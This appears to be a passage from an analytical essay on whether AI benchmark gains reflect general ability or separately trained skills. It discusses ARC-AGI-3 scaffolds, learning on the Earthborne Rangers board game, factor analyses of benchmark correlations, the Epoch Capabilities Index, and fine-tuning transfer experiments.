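The launch scores came from a deliberately bare setup. The prompt stated that the model was playing a game and should try to win, and the model's reply was its only memory from one turn to the next. Researchers at Duke University built a scaffold that let the model write Python code to search its earlier screens and actions. They developed the scaffold on three public games, and the model used it to solve all three in about as many actions as people need.

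The foundation then tried such scaffolds on the rest of the public games, which their builders had not seen. With the Duke scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the performance of specially engineered scaffolds on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. TR87 fits this conclusion badly, because it isn't one of the three games for which the Duke team built its scaffold. The scaffold apparently carried over almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to another, a difference that an average over many games would hide. The TR87 result also shows that the same weights that scored 0% without the scaffold could play the game very well with a better memory.

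By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on 55 unpublished games with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% on the same games with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The tests run through OpenAI's servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak.

With the standard scaffold, the model must choose which notes to keep after each turn, and it loses everything else. The provider's scaffold keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, the two features that had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Neither feature includes advice on how to play ARC games, as a scaffold built for those games would.

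With the standard scaffold, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the provider's scaffold, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with no extra reasoning. Much of the gap between the scaffolds therefore came from Astra losing what it had already worked out in the standard test. It had to rebuild its understanding from short notes, and extra reasoning made up for only part of the loss.

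Which score is better depends on what is being compared. The standard scaffold treats all companies' models alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. For comparing models with people, the provider's scaffold seems fairer, because people remember their earlier moves. The choice matters little for judging whether models have improved, because the standard test closely resembles the one in March, when no model scored above 0.5%. Most of the rise to 62.7% must therefore come from the model.

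With the provider's scaffold, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. The baseline includes only people who completed the level, so Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player. But the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

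Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It used a compact notation of its own to record each game's rules, the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the next several moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote programs for individual games. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added combat rules, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against the screen. Astra wouldn't have needed to do any of this if it were recalling ready-made solutions, though it could have learned the general procedure from practice on similar games.

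ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. The games are small, involve no chance, and have fixed goals, whereas much real work has none of these properties.

The foundation had also tried to make practice on the public games less useful. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics. Its official leaderboard is for systems that haven't been specially prepared for the benchmark, for example by training on computer-generated look-alikes. But a company could still have trained its model on thousands of invented games in the same format, and nobody could tell from the score alone.

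### Learning a board game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 measures how a player handles a game it can finish in a few minutes. Learning a job takes longer and involves correcting mistakes that may become clear only much later. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests this kind of learning with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. Nearly everything in the game happens through cards, so poor vision is unlikely to hold a model back. The segment Epoch AI uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

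In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, Ou and Burnham (2026) had models play this segment 10 or 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could take notes. They knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could experiment before then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an expert who had completed 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

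In Earthborne Rangers, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 often cut their days short by chasing objectives and ignoring nearby dangers, and they still did so after 30 playthroughs. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and gets about 15 rounds out of a day, while random play takes 3.5 points per round and lasts about five rounds. The two models took 2.1 points per round and lasted fewer than eight rounds.

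The models also experimented little. Players choose their deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Ou and Burnham count 32 broad types of deck, yet each model used one type for at least half of its practice games. When Ou and Burnham gave the models a strategy guide from an experienced player, scores rose by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. This suggests that the models' notes were only part of the problem, and that the models also had trouble applying good general advice.

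Ou and Burnham concluded that AI systems were still fairly limited by their training data. They thought focused training could probably improve results on such games, and that AI companies had not made this a priority.

Less than three months later, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. According to a summary of the October update on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, it did so by exploiting a single overpowered card, which lets a player avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. Earlier models had played the card without exploiting its full potential, and the best human tester had also used it. Epoch AI accepts that the strategy is legitimate but has banned the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick".

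Finding an overlooked winning strategy in an unfamiliar game is an achievement, but a perfect score doesn't show that Astra found it through practice. A model that reads well enough might spot the card's potential in the rules. To isolate the effect of practice, Epoch AI compares a model's result after eight practice playthroughs with its result without practice. Each result is the better of two scored playthroughs, and the difference between the two results is the learning score. A model that completes 11 objectives after practice and 9 without it has a learning score of 2.

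In July, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one set-up, and other frontier models had gained between two and three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Since the release of Astra, frontier models have scored higher on average than the median human tester and occasionally matched the best. There were only 13 human testers, all from the benchmark makers' own networks, with varying experience of the game.

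These gains should be treated with some caution because Epoch AI now tests each model only five times in most experiments, and the scores depend on when a model condenses its history. Changing that setting moved GPT-5.5's result by 13.3 percentage points, or nearly three objectives, which is as much as most models gain from practice. Generality Labs, an auditing company hired by Epoch AI, praised the game as a test but thought the note-taking set-up made it harder for models to show what they could learn. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure. If the auditors are right, the July results partly reflected poor note-taking, and the true learning scores may be higher than the published ones.

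The jump from no learning to a gain of two to five objectives is nonetheless hard to explain by stored knowledge of Earthborne Rangers. Training a model on the game would mainly have raised the score it gets without practice, which would leave less room for improvement.

### Improvement over twelve hours

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures improvement by the hour. Five models each worked on 134 real-world tasks for 12 hours while the researchers tracked their average performance. The results closely follow a curve:

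S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the number of hours, S_max is the level the curve would approach with unlimited time, and t_mid is the time at which the model reaches half of that level. A higher β means that more of the improvement happens close to t_mid.

For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max is 0.55, t_mid is 0.8 hours and β is 0.93, so the formula gives about 30% after one hour and 51% after 12. For GLM 5.1, the values are 0.63, 4.8 hours and 0.44, which give 21% after one hour and 38% after 12. GLM 5.1 has the highest fitted ceiling of the five models, but by the same formula it would still be behind Opus 4.8 after 100 hours. That ceiling is too far beyond the measured period to deserve much weight.

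GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved over hours of work on EdgeBench in the same month that they failed to improve over 30 playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers. One possible reason is that EdgeBench's real-world tasks, the kind AI companies sell their models to do, are more like the tasks in training than the game is. Another is that the two benchmarks measure different things. A model can raise its EdgeBench score by working longer on the same task, as a programmer fixes one bug after another, without learning anything useful for the next task. In Earthborne Rangers, every playthrough starts over, and only lessons carry over from earlier ones. EdgeBench's smooth curves show that extra time helps predictably, but not whether the gains come from learning or from continued work.

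### Low transfer, or a growing general ability

The drop at each new ARC-AGI benchmark supports the contingent account. If solving ARC-AGI-2 had required a general ability to work out unknown rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro should have scored above 0.4% on games that members of the public could finish in minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* draws this conclusion about the models of early 2026, saying that they still depended on task-specific training, though this training now covered ways of reasoning about a task as well as the task itself. The flat results on Earthborne Rangers in July also fit this description.

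These drops exaggerate the lack of transfer, however, because designers look for tasks that current models do badly. Epoch AI says it wanted games where AI systems start out weak. ARC Prize tested early versions of its games on AI systems, and it would have had little reason to publish ARC-AGI-3 if Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 70% on a draft. Tasks to which old skills transfer well are therefore less likely to end up in the next benchmark, and low launch scores reflect this selection as much as the models' abilities. The bare scaffold lowered the launch scores further, as the Duke results show.

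Supporters of the deep account can cite the speed of progress, but this is weak evidence unless we also know how much training went into each rise in scores. Models took about five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1, 11 months on ARC-AGI-2 and at most six months on ARC-AGI-3. If a general ability is growing, each new test should take less time than the one before. The same would happen if developers spent more each year on practice tasks and got better at producing them. A company like Birch could halve the time it needs for each benchmark by doubling its budget, even if no skill transferred from one benchmark to the next.

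Astra's other results don't settle this either. Its scores on ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers both jumped in the same release, although the two have little in common beyond being games. A single improvement in learning would explain both gains. The gain was much smaller on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra also worked almost twice as fast. Unequal gains don't prove that the abilities are separate, because the same improvement can add more points on one benchmark than on another, but they do count against the idea that whatever solved ARC-AGI-3 solves everything.

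If OpenAI did train Astra on thousands of invented games, which is the possibility that worries ARC Prize most, the claim that Astra came to the benchmark unprepared would be weaker. But Astra would still have had to apply what it learned to private games whose mechanics hardly overlap with those of the public ones, on first contact and with fewer actions than most successful human players used. That is more than local generalization in Chollet's sense. It would still be unclear how far the ability extends beyond short games with fixed rules.

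The learning scores on Earthborne Rangers suggest that it extends somewhat further, because that game is long, involves chance and has delayed consequences for mistakes. But the scores are small and noisy, and they come from a single game that has been publicly known as a benchmark since July. For games and programming, the claim that models merely accumulate separate skills no longer fits the current evidence well. It was easier to defend in the spring of 2026, when no frontier model could get through the first levels of ARC-AGI-3 efficiently.

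A fairer test of the two accounts would choose its tasks without looking at how current models do on them. A group could commission 100 games now, test them only on people, keep them secret, and release ten for each new generation of models. If models' first-attempt scores rose from one generation to the next while human scores on each batch stayed the same, developers could not have produced the gains by training on those particular games. They could still have trained their models on games in general, so the set would also need some tasks that aren't games.

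## Correlations between benchmark scores

Models that do well at coding usually also do well at mathematics, science questions and puzzles. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and still 0.68 for two from different categories. (Epoch AI's notes on the method give 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

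In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained the results. Researchers now apply methods that grew out of his work to AI, with models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. They look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the variation in scores across benchmarks.

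The same methods help check construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that scores on a mathematics benchmark should correlate with scores on other mathematics benchmarks, and more strongly than with scores on a history quiz. If both correlations are equal, the scores give no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's figures of 0.79 and 0.68 easily meet the first condition but barely meet the second.

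### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis replaces the benchmarks with weighted sums of benchmarks, called components. The weights of the first component capture as much of the variation among models as a single sum can. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Take four invented models and two benchmarks:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Sum of deviations | Difference of deviations |
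|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 25 | −60 | −10 |
| B | 55 | 25 | −20 | 30 |
| C | 45 | 75 | 20 | −30 |
| D | 85 | 75 | 60 | 10 |

The analyst first subtracts each benchmark's average, which is 50 for both. Model B's deviations are therefore 5 in coding and −25 in mathematics, which sum to −20 and differ by 30. The two benchmarks have the same spread here. If they didn't, the analyst would usually rescale them so that the one with the larger spread didn't dominate.

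The correlation between these two benchmarks is 0.6. When two benchmarks have equal spread and correlate positively, the first component weights them equally, so it is proportional to the sum, and the second is proportional to the difference. The squared sums add up to 8,000 and the squared differences to 2,000, so the first component accounts for 80% of the variation and the second for 20%. The first component ranks the models from A to D, while the second shows that B is relatively stronger in coding and C in mathematics.

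Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on scores from benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight results. The first component explained about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 to 0.30 among the 12 most important benchmarks, so it does not simply measure coding or mathematics.

Epoch AI checked which components were more than noise by comparing them with the components of random data of the same shape, a procedure called parallel analysis. The first component was far larger than anything in the random data, the second was borderline and the rest looked like noise. The second had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model acts on a computer over many steps, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on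 it, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest. Burnham, who did the analysis, named the component "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

This component is the basis for Burnham's point that Anthropic's focus on coding did not bring equal strength in mathematics. Its size is borderline and it could be partly noise, so it only slightly favours the contingent account, in which developers invest separately in progress in each domain. The large first component fits that account and the deep account, in which one ability raises all scores, equally well.

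### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a complete table, and real tables are full of gaps because old models rarely take new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. It resembles item response theory, which testing agencies use to compare students who have answered different questions. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is:

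score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how sharply the score rises as capability increases. The formula produces an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. Here are its predictions for three invented models:

| Model | C | Easy benchmark (D = 1, α = 1) | Hard benchmark (D = 3, α = 2) |
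|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Middle | 2 | 73% | 12% |
| New | 3 | 88% | 50% |

Suppose the old model took only the easy benchmark and the new model only the hard one, and both scored 50%. These scores alone aren't enough to compare them, but the middle model took both benchmarks. It scored 73% on the easy one, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the hard one, which puts it one unit below. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder than the easy one, and the new model is two units more capable than the old one.

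The slopes in this example are already known, but Ho and colleagues had to estimate them along with the capabilities and difficulties. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

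The predictions fit well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The exceptions mostly match what the companies are known for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

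The formula gives each model only one capability value, so the index can't be used to test whether capability is a single thing. Its good fit does show that one number is a useful summary. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being excellent in its own domain.

Capability also has no natural unit. Doubling every C and D and halving every α leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It treats a gain of 10 points as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the chosen formula. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 of their original units per year. If they had reported e^C instead of C and rewritten the formula to match, every predicted score would have stayed the same, but capability would have grown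 by 73% a year, so progress would have appeared to accelerate rather than hold steady.

Ho and colleagues compared the index's numbers with an outside measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long people need for them. A gain of 0.55 units corresponded to tasks about 7.6 times as long. This comparison makes the scale easier to interpret, but it relies on one particular collection of tasks.

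### One factor or several

Early studies disagreed about how many abilities lie behind the scores. They used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but tries to separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks, which it labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation.

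The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kearns reports that the three factors correlated with one another and that the statistical fit was below the usual standard, as one might expect with so few models. Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to fit separate factors modelled on human abilities, but their final statistical model included a second, smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Neither study could establish whether one shared ability or several overlapping ones produced the correlations.

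Later studies mostly find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared 96 configurations of frontier models on the same 12 benchmarks, counting one model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. Parallel analysis again supported only one factor. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use, and these correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

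Zhu then tried to predict each work-like benchmark from the other 11. The average of those 11 accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, so the scores contain some information that the average leaves out. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods, which were also the most accurate, while the average did better with methods based on decision trees.

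Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, reached a similar conclusion with a much larger set of 133 benchmarks. They hid some of the scores of 84 models and tried to recover them, which worked best with two factors. They predicted a model's other published scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. In a separate test on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release, the median error was 4.83 points.

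Both results count against the most extreme version of the deep account, in which one number determines every benchmark score. But they only weakly support the contingent account, because the extra factors add so little.

How scores are scaled can affect the results as much as which models are tested. In Kearns's analysis of 19 reasoning tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When he stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, where the same gap in points can represent a larger difference in ability, the largest factor's share fell to 41% and the next one's reached 37%. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation strengthened the dominant factor instead. The percentage of variation a factor explains therefore depends on the particular table of scores and the scale used, so 75% does not mean that three-quarters of AI capability is general.

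### Abilities within benchmarks

An average score can also hide that one benchmark tests several things. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, analyses answers to individual questions using an extension of item response theory that allows for more than one ability. Ai2 applied this method to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure, and found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety.

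Scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks correlated strongly with the reasoning dimension. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, also correlated strongly with it, at 0.85. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model misunderstood the questions. BenchMIRT was 79% accurate at predicting whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly. A method that used only the model's average score on the same benchmark was 70% accurate.

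The reasoning dimension fits the deep account, while the safety dimension shows that models can differ greatly in something that reasoning ability does not determine. But whether a model refuses harmful requests depends partly on what its developer wants, so the separation between safety and reasoning is weak evidence about whether coding and mathematics are separate. The models in the study also date from March 2025 or earlier.

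ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates questions without using any model's answers. It scores each question from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge the question demands. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers used these ratings to predict, with about 88% accuracy, whether models such as GPT-4o would answer new questions correctly. If every benchmark required its own separately trained skill, ratings of general demands should not work so well on new tasks. But a profile of 18 abilities is quite different from a single ability that developers can only raise as a whole.

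Researchers have also extended the Epoch Capabilities Index to four abilities and added groups of people as test-takers. A single scale fits people poorly because most of them find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models show the opposite pattern. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests.

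This version predicts left-out scores better than the one-dimensional index. However, only 6% of its table contains data, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities, so the researchers had to add assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The results are good evidence that people and models have different ability profiles, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four abilities.

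### Models from different years

Putting old and new models in the same table creates correlation even where none exists among models of the same age. Suppose four models come out in each of two years:

| | Coding and mathematics scores of the four models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | (20, 20), (20, 30), (30, 20), (30, 30) | 0 |
| Year 2 | (50, 50), (50, 60), (60, 50), (60, 60) | 0 |
| Both years | All eight | 0.90 |

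A model's coding score does not help predict its mathematics score among models from the same year, but it helps a great deal when the two years are combined, because it indicates how new the model is. The first principal component accounts for half of the variation within each year, the minimum possible with two benchmarks, and 95% when the years are combined. This whole pattern could arise because developers bought practice tasks for both subjects between the two years.

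The real data show some of this effect. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much release dates contribute to the correlations. For 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. After he subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date, the first component still accounted for 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true drop could be anywhere from zero to over 30 percentage points. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, which reduced the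 average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

Shared progress over time explains part of the general factor but apparently not most of it. This is modest evidence against the simplest contingent explanation, in which all companies improve everything at the same pace and the scores of models of the same age don't correlate across benchmarks. It doesn't rule out a more realistic version, in which one company spends ten times as much as another on practice in every domain. That company's models would lead others of the same age in every domain, even if no skill transfers. Adjusting for date also removes real improvement, because newer models are generally better, so the adjusted figure isn't a purer measure of general ability.

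Krakauer also argues that the general factor has been weakening as companies specialise. With five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure comes from just seven models. On a slightly different set of four benchmarks, it accounted for 64% of the variation among four later models. No second factor passed his statistical tests in any period.

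Specialisation could cause such a decline, but so could a narrowing of the gaps in ability between top models. Suppose a single ability determines both coding and mathematics scores, and each score also contains random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across models, the correlation is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If that standard deviation falls to 5 points, the correlation drops to 0.5, although one ability still determines both scores. Krakauer's decline is therefore very weak evidence for the contingent account.

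### Missing scores and the choice of benchmarks

Some models have not been tested on every benchmark, so researchers have to decide how to handle the missing scores. In the analysis that found Claudiness, Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This is a reasonable way to predict scores, but it assumes that models with similar known scores would also have similar scores on the other benchmarks. If a model is excellent at coding and unusually bad at vision, but nobody has tested its vision, the estimated vision score will be too high. The method can therefore make models' profiles look more alike than they are.

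Zhu avoided estimating missing scores by using only configurations with complete results, which left 96 of 548. These are mostly models that someone considered important enough to test on everything. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had scores for 23.3% of their table, and popular models and benchmarks were heavily represented. Many of the scores came from the models' developers, who decide which results to publish. When a company leaves out a benchmark on which its model did badly, it removes evidence that the model's abilities are uneven.

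The benchmarks in the index are not a random sample of tasks either. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Economic value and wide use would lead developers to prepare for a benchmark, so the contingent account predicts high correlations among the benchmarks in the index. Tasks that few customers care about would be more informative, but they are the least likely to be included.

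The choice of benchmarks also affects how many dimensions researchers find. Ten of BenchMIRT's 16 benchmarks tested safety, which made it easier for safety to emerge as a main dimension. Ai2 accepts that another selection could produce different dimensions. Zhu left out the collection's only benchmark with images because including it would have reduced the sample from 96 to at most 66. His single factor therefore describes only text-based tasks. Even splitting a benchmark into two similar halves changes the Epoch Capabilities Index slightly, because it doubles the weight of the same questions.

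### Why correlated scores don't reveal their cause

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the general factor in human test scores corresponds to anything in the mind. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on many small abilities and that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same ones. Suppose 100 skills vary independently and by the same amount among models, and each benchmark depends equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks will share 36 skills on average, so their correlation will average 36/60, or 0.6. The scores will show a large general factor even though no general ability exists.

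Some skills certainly help language models in more than one domain. For example, reading instructions carefully, keeping track of intermediate results and checking an answer are useful in coding, science and mathematics. Training that improved one of these skills would raise scores in several domains, which would be real transfer even without a single ability behind everything. Both the deep and the contingent accounts leave out this middle possibility, and we can't use correlations to distinguish it from either.

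Dhar and colleagues make a related point using the example of an engineer who designs a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer can try to improve the robot's average performance across the three sports without assuming that it has athletic intelligence. Whether it has this ability still matters for predicting how well it would play tennis, but its results in the first three sports can't settle that question.

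The two accounts disagree about how training on coding alone would affect performance in mathematics, and a table of finished models' scores does not show this either.

### Rankings after equal preparation

A partial remedy is to change how well prepared the models are and see how the correlations change. Moritz Hardt proposes doing this by giving every model the same practice before a test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried it with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of language, common sense, science and medicine. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training questions, 1,464 copies in all, then tested each copy on other questions from the same benchmark.

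Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares models two at a time. Without fine-tuning, the average was 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time. With fine-tuning, it rose to 0.76, or agreement about 88% of the time. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone.

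So much of the disagreement between ordinary benchmarks comes from uneven preparation. A model may lead on one test and trail on another because its developer happened to include more training material relevant to the first. This supports the contingent account of why published scores differ. But if models had only separately trained skills, there would be no obvious reason for equal practice to make their rankings on different benchmarks agree so closely. The rankings after equal practice seem to reflect how much a model can gain from practice, which looks like a fairly general property.

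That property may come largely from pretraining. Among models with no instruction training, those that predicted ordinary text better before fine-tuning also tended to do better on the benchmarks afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. The main component also rose with the computing power used for pretraining. Bigger or better-trained models thus tend to make better use of fine-tuning in many subjects.

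For models of this kind, the experiment is stronger evidence for a shared ability than any of the correlations in published tables, because it removes one of the main ways developers can influence the scores. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range of sizes makes a common ranking more likely. All of them are much smaller than today's leading models, and most of the tests had short answers. It is unknown whether the result would hold for frontier models doing long agentic tasks, partly because some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

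Models could rank in the same order on every benchmark even at Birch, the invented company that must buy practice for each benchmark separately. Its larger models might learn more from each batch of practice tasks in every subject, even if practice in coding did nothing for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained each copy of a model for one benchmark and tested it only on that benchmark, so their results can't show whether the practice would have helped with any of the other 23.

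## Training experiments on transfer between benchmarks

Researchers can test whether training on one benchmark helps with another by training a copy of a model on the first and comparing it with the original on the second. The two models differ only in that training, so a consistent difference in their scores must come from it.

This comparison doesn't show which part of the training mattered. If a model gets better at mathematics after practising chess, it may have learned to plan, or it may only have learned to state its answers clearly, as it would from almost any training. Distinguishing between these explanations requires training another copy of the model on a different task for just as long, which few of the experiments below do.

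### From ImageNet to other images

Researchers studied transfer in image recognition before language models became common. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Kornblith, Shlens and Le adapted 16 neural networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image datasets. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.96 when the whole network was retrained and 0.99 when only a final layer was trained. However, some training techniques that slightly raised ImageNet accuracy made networks whose earlier layers were left fixed much less useful for other images.

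Most of those datasets were standard benchmarks. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested networks on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as recognising animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. On several, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. ImageNet progress therefore carried over well to other benchmarks but much less reliably to practical tasks. Most of this evidence comes from comparing different networks, though, so differences in their design could explain part of the pattern.

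### From SWE-bench to other coding tasks

The web framework Django accounts for 46% of SWE-bench Verified. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if training on SWE-bench-style tasks makes a model a better programmer, the model should also do better on other tasks in Django's code. They built three such tests: writing a function from its description (generation), writing the second half of a function (completion), and finding and fixing a deliberately broken function (repair). They also included LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, as a test less similar to the training tasks.

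They then tested seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned to fix bugs as agents. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the model it was fine-tuned from.

| Model | SWE-bench | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
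| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, scores rose in 10 of the 28 comparisons and fell in 18. Generation improved for six of the seven models, though only by a few points, while completion and repair got worse for six of the seven. Each result comes from a single run, so the smallest changes mean little.

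The tests also put these models at a disadvantage, because they allowed no tools and only one attempt, while the models' developers had trained them to search a repository and run commands. OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to follow the instructions, which probably explains much of their largest losses. The other models mostly kept to the required format, but three of them still lost between 5.6 and 7.2 points on repair.

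Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of two models, training each copy on one type of Django task. Every copy improved on the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tests rose in only 5 of 18 comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on completion fell from 52.9% to 19.8% on generation because it had overfitted to the output format of completion. Training on repair, however, raised the 32-billion-parameter model's generation score by 5 points, not far below the 7 points it gained from training on generation.

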